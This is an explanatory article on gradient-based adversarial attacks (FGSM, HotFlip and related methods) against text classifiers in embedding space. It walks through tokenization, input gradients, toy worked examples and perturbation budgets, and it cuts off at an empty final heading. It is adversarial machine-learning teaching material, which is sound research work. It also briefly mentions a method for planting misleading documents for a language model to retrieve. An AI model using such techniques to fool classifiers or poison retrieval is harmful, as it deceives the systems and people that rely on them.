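# Gradient-based attacks on text classifiers in embedding space: FGSM, PGD and DeepFool

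## How a text classifier turns words into numbers

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a film review. A gradient-based attack in embedding space slightly changes the numbers that stand for the words to make the classifier give a wrong label. Researchers first built the best-known methods of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool, for images, which are already grids of numbers that a program can change slightly. The classifier has to convert a sentence from characters into numbers, and most of what is distinctive about these attacks on text comes from that conversion.

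A text classifier's user doesn't see the words being turned into numbers. In *Behind the pipeline*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course on language models, a sentiment classifier receives the sentence "I hate this so much!" and returns the label "negative" with a probability of 0.9995.

### From characters to embeddings

The tokenizer is the first program to process a review such as "dessert was good". It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the classifier's fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary includes pieces because any list of whole words will miss some. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, that the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text. If the vocabulary lacks "lower" but contains "low" and "er", the tokenizer can represent the word with those two pieces.

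Byte-pair encoding is a common way to choose the pieces. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy text "set new new renew reset renew", it first joins "n" and "e", which occur together four times, and then joins "ne" to "w". After tens of thousands of merges on real text, the vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and most English words are single tokens. The split depends on small details such as capitalization. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o has one token for "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence but uses two, "Any" and "how", when the word is capitalized at the start of a sentence.

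The tokenizer outputs a list of integers, each giving a token's place in the vocabulary. These integers are only labels, so tokens 4,000 and 4,001 are not necessarily similar. A one-hot vector carries the same information in another form. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. In lecture slides, Krishna (2026) writes out "motel" and "hotel" in this way. Nothing in the two vectors shows that the words are related, because any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart.

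The classifier therefore replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of real numbers. It keeps all the embeddings in one table, the embedding matrix E, with a row for each token and a column for each number in an embedding. Fetching a row is the same operation as multiplying the token's one-hot vector by E, as Bunescu, in *Text Classification and Language Modeling with Neural Networks*, shows: the zeros cancel every row except one. Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens "good", "decent" and "bad", with the embeddings (1, 1), (1.5, 0.4) and (−0.8, −0.6). The one-hot vector for "decent" is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the three rows gives

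0·(1, 1) + 1·(1.5, 0.4) + 0·(−0.8, −0.6) = (1.5, 0.4).

Real embeddings are much longer. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used 256 numbers per word for film reviews and 512 for their other datasets. At 256 numbers each, the embeddings for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens form a table of 12.8 million numbers.

A training procedure finds these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings, even when their meanings differ. When Miyato and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline classifier, "great" came first, "decent" second and "bad" third. They attribute this to having first trained the network to predict words in running text, where "good" and "bad" can modify the same nouns.

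### From embeddings to a label

"Dessert was good" is now a stack of three embeddings, and a longer review would give a taller stack. A simple classifier first reduces the stack to a fixed size by mean pooling, which averages the embeddings number by number. The average x then passes through a small neural network:

h = σ(xW + b)
z = hU

Here W and U are matrices and b is a vector. Their entries are the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The function σ applies a nonlinear transformation to each number, for instance by mapping it into the range from 0 to 1. Without this nonlinearity, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and the second layer would add nothing.

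Averaging discards word order, so stronger classifiers use other designs. Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that processes the embeddings one at a time and updates a running summary. Transformers, the design behind current language models, process all positions in parallel and let each position use information from the others. In all these designs, every step after the lookup is arithmetic on real numbers.

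The vector z contains one score for each class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. The margin is that class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the input changes, the margin is still measured for the originally predicted class, so the label changes when the margin falls below zero.

The classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. *Neural Networks*, another chapter of the textbook, gives an example with six scores: 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. The fifth class has the highest probability, 0.74, and the fourth has the second highest, 0.10. The margin between their scores is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.

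The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the textbook's example, the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30, if the fifth class is correct, and about 2.3 if the second most probable class is correct. The loss would be zero if the correct class had a probability of 1. With only two classes, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class over the other, so it rises whenever the margin falls.

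### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Let the first two words of the review stay as they are, and let only the third vary. Its embedding is e = (e1, e2), and the vocabulary for that position is the three-word one above. Let the classifier average the embeddings and compute its scores directly from the average, with no hidden layer. "Dessert" and "was" then contribute a constant, which merges with the classifier's own constant term, and the margin of "favourable" over "unfavourable" takes the form

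f(e) = 3·e1 + 4·e2 − 2.

A positive value means a favourable review. For "good" the sum is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, and the sums for the other two words are calculated the same way. The loss in the last column is calculated with "favourable" as the correct label.

| Third word | Embedding | Margin | Probability of "favourable" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| decent | (1.5, 0.4) | 4.1 | 0.9837 | 0.0164 |
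| bad | (−0.8, −0.6) | −6.8 | 0.0011 | 6.80 |

The three words can be plotted as three points on a plane. The points where f(e) = 0 form a straight line that separates "good" and "decent" from "bad". The formula gives a margin for every point on the plane, including points that are not the embedding of any word, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 1.5.

The example simplifies two things. A real margin is a curved function of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so its boundary is not a straight line. The example also places "bad" further from "good" than "decent" is, as one would hope, but the neighbour list of Miyato and colleagues shows that real embeddings do not guarantee this.

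### The gradient used in training and the gradient of an input

A derivative is the rate at which a result changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. The *Neural Networks* chapter works through L = c(a + 2b) with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, so that L = −10. The derivative of L with respect to b is −4, so raising b from 1 to 1.01 lowers L by 0.04, to −10.04. The gradient is the list of all such derivatives.

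Backpropagation is the standard way to compute a gradient in a neural network. It splits the calculation into single steps and works backwards from the result, multiplying the derivatives of the steps. In the textbook's example, the steps from L back to b are the multiplication by c, the addition and the doubling of b. Their derivatives are −2, 1 and 2, so the derivative of L with respect to b is −2 × 1 × 2 = −4.

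Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The training program holds the texts fixed, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The backward pass can also continue to the numbers that entered the network. With the weights held fixed, this gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss on one text changes with each number in its input. A tutorial from PyTorch, a machine-learning software library, explains that an attack uses this gradient to adjust the input so that the loss rises, instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

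The small classifier shows how the training gradient and the input gradient differ. For the word "good" with the correct label "favourable", both contain the factor −0.0067, which is the predicted probability minus 1. The training gradient for the weights 3 and 4 is this factor times the embedding (1, 1), or (−0.0067, −0.0067). The input gradient for the embedding is the factor times the weights, or about (−0.020, −0.027). Both entries are negative, so lowering either e1 or e2 raises the loss, and lowering e2 raises it faster. The margin's gradient with respect to e is (3, 4) at every point because f is linear, so lowering e2 also reduces the margin faster than lowering e1 does. In a real network the gradient varies between points, so it is reliable only for small steps.

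The embedding matrix is usually part of the model's weights, so training can change the embeddings too. If "good" occurs twice in a review, both occurrences use the same row of the matrix, so a training step changes them identically. But the input gradient has separate entries for each occurrence. The film reviews that Miyato and colleagues used average 239 words. At 256 numbers per word, the input gradient for a review of that length has about 61,000 entries.

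### Adversarial examples and white-box access

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example roughly as an input designed to make a model err while still looking ordinary to a person. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) expresses the model's error in symbols. If the classifier gives the input x its correct label y, an adversarial example is x + η, where η is a perturbation chosen so that the classifier gives a different label. The other condition, that a person would still label x + η as y, has no such formula.

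For images, limiting the size of the perturbation largely ensures that the correct label stays the same. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted each pixel value up or down by .007, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. On the scale that GoogLeNet uses, .007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same, so the second still clearly shows a panda. Text has no equally safe small change. Zhang and colleagues observe that readers easily notice a changed word, and that the change may alter the meaning of the whole sentence.

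Goodfellow and colleagues needed the input gradient to choose which pixels to raise and which to lower. Computing it by backpropagation requires the network's weights, and an attack that relies on access to them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access lets an attacker calculate more, but it does not by itself widen the range of inputs the attacker can submit. For example, someone who has downloaded the weights of a review site's classifier can compute the input gradient of any review exactly, but still has to post the review as text.

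## Why the gradient step is taken on embeddings and not on tokens

An attacker who has computed the input gradient of a review still has to decide which numbers to move along it. The usual argument for moving the embeddings has four premises:

1. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool need inputs that can move by small amounts.
2. Tokens cannot move by small amounts, because a one-hot vector that has moved slightly no longer stands for any token.
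3. Embeddings are vectors of real numbers, and the network is differentiable in them, so they can move by any amount in any direction.
4. Nearby embeddings stand for similar words, so a small move should be a small change of meaning.

The premise about the three methods holds because each relies on the gradient at the current input, which is a good guide only for small steps. The premise about differentiability almost holds. ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, has no derivative at zero, but software assigns a value there. The other two premises need more care, because many papers defend the one about tokens with a false reason, and the one about meaning is only partly true.

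### A gradient without a legal step

One can take the gradient with respect to a token's one-hot vector by treating its entries as continuous, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out. The lack of a token gradient therefore cannot be the reason for taking the step on embeddings. However, *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021) states that the discreteness of language makes such a gradient impossible to estimate, and the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) also treats gradients with respect to a discrete input as the obstacle. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives discreteness as the reason gradient-based optimization is unavailable, but then presents a gradient-based attack on text.

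The derivation is short. Let x be the one-hot vector at one position, so that the embedding is e = xE, and let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to e. Raising the entry x_k by a small amount t adds t times row k of the embedding matrix to e. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂x_k = Σ_j E_kj · g_j,

or, for the whole vocabulary at once,

∇_x L = E g.

The one-hot gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the dot product of that token's embedding with the embedding gradient. The calculation doesn't require x to be a one-hot vector, since any vector of the right length can be multiplied by the embedding matrix E.

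The same rule holds for the margin, which is easier to follow in the small classifier. The margin's gradient with respect to the embedding is (3, 4) there, and multiplying the embedding matrix by this gradient gives 7 for "good", 6.1 for "decent" and −4.8 for "bad".

Suppose that an attacker applies FGSM to the one-hot vector of "good" with a step of 0.1. Every entry moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, so (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, −0.1, 0.1), which is nine tenths of "good", minus a tenth of "decent", plus a tenth of "bad". The classifier turns this into the embedding (0.67, 0.80), and the margin falls from 5 to 3.21. But no review that anyone could type produces this input, because the only legal inputs at this position are the three one-hot vectors. These are all √2 apart in the L2 norm, so every legal step has the same length and an attacker cannot take a smaller one. This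 is also why Miyato and colleagues perturb embeddings instead.

However, taking the step on embeddings does not ensure that it ends at a real token. The point (0.67, 0.80) is not a row of the embedding matrix, whether the attacker reached it by shifting the embedding or the one-hot vector. Both kinds of step can normally reach the same points, because with 50,000 tokens and only 256 numbers per embedding, some shift of the one-hot vector will produce any given shift of the embedding.

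Embeddings can place some words closer together than others, whereas one-hot vectors place "decent" and "bad" equally far from "good". In the small classifier's embeddings, "decent" is 0.78 from "good" and "bad" is 2.41 from it, so limiting the size of a move may also limit the change in meaning. The case for embeddings over one-hot vectors therefore depends mostly on the premise that nearby embeddings represent similar words.

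### FGSM on characters

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM directly to text. Their classifier took one-hot character vectors as input and sorted encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes, such as companies, buildings and films. It correctly labelled a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle as a means of transportation. FGSM changed the label to "Company". It left most of the original letters intact but filled the spaces between words with stray letters, producing strings like "TheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle".

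Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the characters with the largest gradients. This kept most of the spaces, but "purpose motorcycle" became "purboce matorcycle", which any reader would notice. They show one text and give no success rate, so the experiment is only an illustration. Still, one would expect this failure, because FGSM changes every entry of the input by the same small amount. In a photograph, nobody sees such a small change. A character can only stay the same or become a different character, so spreading the change over a whole text leaves visible errors throughout.

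### Antonyms

Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms share contexts much as synonyms do. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the opposites fill the same slot. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, call this the distributional paradox of antonyms.

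*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared thousands of synonym and antonym pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarities of the synonym pairs and the antonym pairs had much the same distribution, in both older and newer word embeddings. When the words were shuffled into random pairs, the distribution was visibly different. Across the vocabulary, closeness therefore carries information about how words are related, but it does not separate synonyms from antonyms.

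This matters a good deal for an attack on a sentiment classifier. In Miyato and colleagues' list of the nearest neighbours of "good", "excellent" comes just after "bad", so any distance limit that lets "good" become "excellent" also lets it become "bad".

An attack follows the gradient rather than choosing among the neighbours at random. A sentiment classifier that works must give "good" and "bad" very different scores. In the small classifier, the direction in which the margin falls fastest points almost straight from "good" to "bad", with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Its similarity with the direction from "good" to "decent" is 0.23. The premise that neighbours have similar meanings is therefore least reliable in the direction the attack follows.

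A network's inner layers retain the difference between synonyms and antonyms, even if plain distance between embeddings does not show it. Diera and Scherp trained simple classifiers on the inner layers of three language models to recognize how two words are related. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy averaged over the layers was 91% for antonyms and 72% for synonyms.

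Counter-fitting corrects the distances between word embeddings by pushing known antonyms apart and pulling known synonyms together, so it needs a dictionary of both. It does not correct an attack's gradient step, because the classifier under attack uses its own embeddings. An attacker can use the corrected embeddings only as a separate check on candidate words.

### HotFlip

If the legal steps are all long, an attacker can also accept long steps and use the gradient to choose among them. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) does this by replacing whole tokens with other tokens, so every text it considers is one that somebody could type. The original version treats single characters as tokens.

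Replacing token a with token b changes the one-hot vector by −1 at a's place and +1 at b's place. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the gradient times this vector:

estimated rise in loss = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

Since the one-hot gradient is E g, the same estimate in terms of embeddings is

(e_b − e_a) · g.

This second form appears in recent work on quite different problems, including *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). *CamoDocs* (2026), which is about planting misleading documents where a language model will look them up, uses this form to rank all candidate tokens with a single multiplication by the embedding matrix.

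With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 239-word review has about 12 million possible single swaps. Computing the exact loss for each would take 12 million runs of the classifier. HotFlip instead estimates the loss for every swap from one forward and one backward pass.

In the small classifier, swapping "good" for "bad" changes the margin by an estimated −4.8 − 7 = −11.8, and swapping it for "decent" changes it by an estimated 6.1 − 7 = −0.9. HotFlip without further constraints therefore picks "bad". The margin falls from 5 to −6.8 and the label changes to "unfavourable", but this label is correct because the review now says that dessert was bad.

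One swap is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising texts at each step. It computes a fresh gradient for each text, estimates the effect of each possible next swap, and adds that estimate to the total for the swaps already made. With a beam of width b and at most r swaps, this takes on the order of b·r forward passes and as many backward passes. HotFlip can also insert or delete a character. Either edit counts as a series of swaps, because all later characters in the word shift by one place. HotFlip scales down the estimate for these edits according to the number of swaps.

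Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the character version on news items in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. A swap could misspell a word but not turn it into another word in the vocabulary. In one item about the township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong label. When the required confidence was 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the original items to 85.71% on the altered ones.

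HotFlip did far worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier and restricted the swaps, because one like "good" for "bad" would change the meaning. The two words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and be the same part of speech. They could not be forms of the same word, and very common function words could not be replaced. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Some of the 41 are odd. For example, replacing "good" with the stronger "terrific" in a scornful review was enough to change the label.

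The same problem occurs in the small classifier. "Decent" passes the test, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to "good", while "bad" fails it. But "decent" leaves the margin at 4.1, so the label stays the same. In real embeddings, a threshold of 0.8 can exclude nearly every other word. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, even the closest neighbour of "great" had a similarity of about 0.76.

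### Judging a long jump by a local slope

HotFlip's estimate uses the slope at the original token to predict the loss at another token that may be far away. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, write out the error:

L(e_b) = L(e_a) + (e_b − e_a) · g + O(‖e_b − e_a‖²).

The estimate omits the last term. If the loss is smooth, this term grows at most with the square of the distance, so it is negligible for a tiny step but can dominate for a long one. Lei and colleagues add that ReLU breaks the smoothness, and that the embeddings of synonyms may not be very close to each other. An embedding attack can keep the error small by taking small steps, but the result then lies between tokens. HotFlip always lands on a token, so it cannot reduce the error this way.

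The error can be large even in the small classifier. The loss gradient at "good" is (−0.020, −0.027), so HotFlip estimates that switching to "bad" will raise the loss by 0.079. The true rise is 6.79, about 86 times as much. The loss curve is almost flat at "good" because the classifier already gives the correct label a probability close to 1, and it becomes steep only as the margin falls. HotFlip still ranks "bad" above "decent", because the margin here is linear and the loss always rises as the margin falls. In a deep network the margin is curved too, so the ranking can also be wrong.

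Liang and colleagues published numbers that allow the same check on a real classifier. When they changed "film" to "flim" in the description of a film, the predicted label went from "Film" at 99.6% to "Company" at 99.0%. Their one-hot gradients for the two swapped letters add up to an estimated rise in loss of about 0.07. If the loss was the usual cross-entropy, the true rise was at least 4.6.

The remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the classifier on them. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) did this in *White-to-Black* with a classifier of toxic comments, because HotFlip's estimate is "not guaranteed to be correct". Plain HotFlip without a beam needed 13.8 character swaps on average to change the label. A beam of five cut this to 4.6, and checking the candidates cut it to 3.2. Each attack with checking took more than five times as long as with the beam of five. Most of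 the difference in swaps came from comments full of repeated profanities. For the other 85% of comments, the averages were 2.24, 2.18 and 1.66, in the same order.

The gap is wider for word swaps. Lei and colleagues compared three ways of choosing replacements from the same lists of similar words, changing at most 20% of the words in a text. Their own method uses the gradient only to find the five words the classifier is most sensitive to, then runs the classifier on combinations of replacements for those words. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

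| Texts | First-order estimate only | Classifier tests one word at a time | Gradient finds the words, classifier tests combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined method took less than twice as long as the first-order estimate. Part of its advantage over testing one word at a time may be specific to this experiment, because the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units on every run, and that noise could hide the effect of a single word.

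In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token instead of assigning labels. They allowed swaps at 30% of the positions in a text. The mean loss was 3.92 on unaltered text, 8.52 after random swaps, and 8.91 after swapping in the tokens ranked first by the gradient. When they tested the 100 top-ranked candidates at each position and kept the best, the loss reached 11.65. The top-ranked token was thus often a poor choice, but the top 100 contained much better ones.

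*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) instead replaces the word with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word, before measuring the gradient and estimating the effect of each candidate word. The gradient then no longer depends on the original word, but each position needs its own run of the classifier, and the mask's embedding is still far from those of real words.

Even an exact test of every single-token swap would miss some attacks. Madsen and colleagues point out that a search that changes one token at a time cannot identify effects that need several changes at once, such as a double negative. Lei and colleagues test combinations of changes, which can catch some of these effects, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words.

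## What the size of a perturbation means in embedding space

An embedding attack can take steps of any length, so somebody has to decide how long a step may be. The usual way is to set a budget, ε, and to allow any perturbation whose norm is at most ε. Two norms are common. For a perturbation r with n coordinates they are

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)
‖r‖∞ = the largest of |r₁|, |r₂|, …, |rₙ|

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is its largest change in any single coordinate. In two dimensions, an L2 budget allows any point in a disc centred on the embedding, and an L-infinity budget allows any point in a square centred on it.

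The choice of norm matters even in the small classifier. The margin of "good" is 5, and its gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so the shortest L2 move to the boundary has length 5/5 = 1 and ends at (0.4, 0.2). An L-infinity limit lets both coordinates fall by the full amount at once, so the margin drops by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit and the boundary is 5/7, or about 0.71, away. A budget of 0.8 is therefore enough to change the label under L-infinity but not under L2.

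The gap widens with dimension, because the L2 length of a perturbation across n coordinates can be up to √n times its L-infinity norm. A sign step, as in FGSM, reaches this maximum when it moves every coordinate by the same amount. In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) took sign steps of 0.25 to 0.40 on GloVe, a public table of word embeddings with 300 numbers per word. A step of 0.4 has an L2 length of up to 0.4 × √300, or about 6.9, for each word. They cut or padded film reviews to 400 words, which makes 120,000 coordinates, so the L2 length of the whole perturbation can reach 0.4 × √120,000, or about 139. It may be shorter, because coordinates with zero gradient do not move. Their network keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so some words may have no influence on the scores and therefore zero gradient.

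### One budget per token or one per text

An L2 budget can apply to each token separately or to the whole text. *InfoBERT* (2020) uses a limit per token: if rᵢ is the perturbation of token i, then ‖rᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i. Miyato and colleagues instead join all the embeddings of a review into one long vector and limit the length of its perturbation:

√(‖r₁‖₂² + ‖r₂‖₂² + … + ‖r_T‖₂²) ≤ ε.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a method for training language models on perturbed embeddings, uses the same limit, stated in terms of the Frobenius norm. With the L-infinity norm, limiting the perturbation of the whole text is the same as limiting that of each token, because the largest coordinate of the perturbation across the text is below ε exactly when the largest coordinate for every token is.

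For L2 the difference is large. Miyato and colleagues used ε = 5 when they compared training methods on film reviews. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a 239-word review, each word moves by 5/√239, or about 0.32. In a 20-word snippet, each word moves by about 1.12. The same ε also allows a single word to move by 5 if the others don't move.

In a classifier that averages its embeddings, a fixed whole-text budget becomes weaker as texts get longer. If the text has T tokens, a whole-text budget of ε can move the average by at most ε/√T, which happens when every token moves by the same vector. A per-token budget of ε can move the average by up to ε at any length.

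In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2021) object that a whole-text limit does not account for which tokens matter. They multiply each token's perturbation by the ratio of that perturbation's length to the longest in the text, then still apply a whole-text limit. The objection seems a little overstated, since a single step along the gradient already moves tokens with large gradients further. But a whole-text limit does allow nearly all of the perturbation to fall on one token.

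### How far apart words are

To interpret a length of 6.9, we need to know how far apart words are. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured these distances in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, which studies how to hide private words by adding noise to their embeddings. They took 5,000 random words from each of several public embedding tables and averaged half the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour. The table below doubles their figures to give full distances.

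| Embedding table | Numbers per word | Mean L2 distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe-Twitter | 25 | 2.2 |
| GloVe-Twitter | 200 | 5.4 |
| GloVe-Wiki | 50 | 2.7 |
| GloVe-Wiki | 300 | 5.8 |
| fastText | 300 | 3.0 |
| Word2Vec | 300 | 1.5 |

A step of 6.9 is thus about 1.2 times the typical distance to the nearest word in GloVe-Wiki, 2.3 times in fastText and 4.5 times in Word2Vec. All three use 300 numbers per word, so dimension alone does not explain the difference. Gong and colleagues used a different GloVe table, trained on more text, so none of these ratios applies exactly to their experiment.

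Even a step longer than the distance to the nearest word need not end nearer to that word. Asghar and colleagues prove that a perturbed embedding stays closer to its original word w than to another word x as long as

‖r‖₂ · cos θ < ½ ‖w − x‖₂,

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction from w to x. Only the part of the step that points towards x counts. In 300 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√300, or 0.06, with any given direction. A random step of length 6.9 therefore moves only about 0.4 towards a particular neighbour, and in GloVe-Wiki it would have to move 2.9. A gradient step is not random, so it may do better, but its length does not tell us how much better.

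Distances also vary within one table. In BERT, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found that the mean distance to the three nearest neighbours was 0.77 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group they measured (*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*). *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) found the same pattern using word frequencies from a different set of texts. For the frequent words, averaging over the seven nearest neighbours instead of three raises the distance only to 0.87, so a budget just large enough to reach a word's nearest neighbour needs only a small increase to reach several more.

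*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports L-infinity distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. Across all 30,522 tokens, the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030. The paper's perturbation budgets were 0.001 to 0.002, or 3% to 7% of the smallest distance. A sign step of 0.4 would be nearly four times the median.

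Some papers set a minimum cosine similarity between words instead of a maximum distance. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that the two limits are equivalent when all embeddings have length 1, because the distance is then √(2 − 2 cos θ). A minimum similarity of 0.8, the threshold in HotFlip's word experiment, then corresponds to a maximum distance of 0.63. When lengths differ, two embeddings can point in the same direction and still be far apart.

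### Why a raw budget does not carry over between models

Suppose that the first layer of a classifier computes eW + b from an embedding e. Multiply every embedding by a positive number c and divide W by c. Then

(ce)(W/c) + b = eW + b,

so the classifier gives every text exactly the same scores as before. But a perturbation r of the old embedding now has to become cr to have the same effect, since (ce + cr)(W/c) = (e + r)W. The smallest perturbation that changes the label is therefore c times as long, in both norms.

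With c = 10, "good" in the small classifier moves from (1, 1) to (10, 10), and the margin becomes 0.3·e1 + 0.4·e2 − 2. The margin at "good" is still 5, but its gradient now has length 0.5, so the distance to the boundary grows from 1 to 10. An attacker with a budget of 2 could cross the boundary before the rescaling but no longer can. A large enough c can therefore make a classifier look robust at any fixed budget without changing its answer on any text.

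Dividing the budget by the distance between neighbouring words corrects for the scaling only if all coordinates grow together, so that this distance also grows tenfold. If we instead multiply only e2 by 10 and divide its weight by 10, the predictions again stay the same, but the boundary goes from 1.28 times as far from "good" as "decent" is to 0.27 times as far. So even the ratio depends partly on how the model stores its embeddings.

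Real models store word vectors at different scales. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (2019) compared 319,000 words that occur in both GloVe and fastText, and found that distances to neighbouring words were distributed differently in the two models, even when the vectors had the same dimension. It warns that a noise setting chosen for one metric cannot be transferred to another.

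### Layer normalization

Layer normalization, a step in transformers, seems to solve the problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Before the learned weights and constants are applied, the result has length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, however long the input was. Multiplying the input by 10 therefore doesn't change the output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

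Normalization makes rescaling easier if the attack perturbs embeddings before this step. BERT adds a token's embedding, a vector for its position and a vector for its segment of the text, then normalizes the sum. Multiplying all three by 10 leaves the predictions the same without any compensating change in the other weights, but makes the distance to the boundary ten times as large. GPT-2 adds each layer's output to the unnormalized vector, so one has to multiply those outputs by 10 as well. The last normalization then removes the factor.

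It therefore matters a good deal whether a budget applies before or after normalization. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports that GPT-2's embeddings have an average length of 3.96, and that normalization increases this to about 27.7 while hardly changing their direction. A perturbation of length 1 is about a quarter of the average embedding's length before normalization and less than 4% afterwards.

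Perturbing after the normalization gives ε a more consistent meaning, because every vector then has the same length, at least before the learned weights are applied. *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes a successor to BERT, reports that embedding lengths differ between words and between models, with more variation in larger models, and that this made training on perturbed embeddings unstable. Its training method therefore normalizes the embeddings before perturbing them.

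The BERT-tiny figures above may mix the two scales. Zhang and colleagues measure neighbour distances in the raw embedding table, but they add their perturbations after the embedding step, and their analysis has no normalization between the perturbation and the first attention scores. Since BERT normalizes its embeddings before computing those scores, the 3% to 7% probably compares perturbations of normalized embeddings with distances between raw ones.

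### Normalizing by word frequency

During training, rescaling is more than a theoretical worry. If a model pays a penalty for errors on perturbed embeddings and the budget is fixed, it can lower the penalty by growing its embeddings until the perturbations are negligible. Miyato and colleagues block this escape by replacing each embedding v_k with

v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v),

where

E(v) = Σ_j f_j v_j and Var(v) = Σ_j f_j (v_j − E(v))².

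Here f_j is the frequency of word j in the training texts, and the calculation runs separately for each coordinate. Weighting by frequency gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1 over all word occurrences in those texts, so thousands of rare words cannot dominate the scale.

If all embeddings grow tenfold, their mean and standard deviation do too, so v̄_k stays the same. In the small classifier with equally frequent words, the normalized "good" is about (0.44, 1.11) and lies 1.26 from the boundary. Its position and distance stay the same whether both coordinates of the original embeddings are multiplied by 10 or only the second.

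The normalization also makes the budget of 5 easier to interpret. With 256 coordinates of variance 1, a typical embedding has length √256 = 16. The combined embeddings of a 239-word review have length about 247, so the budget is about 2% of the input's length. Zhu and colleagues train the embedding matrix but do not require normalized embeddings, so their model could in principle still reduce the effect of the perturbation by learning larger embeddings.

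### Why pixels are different

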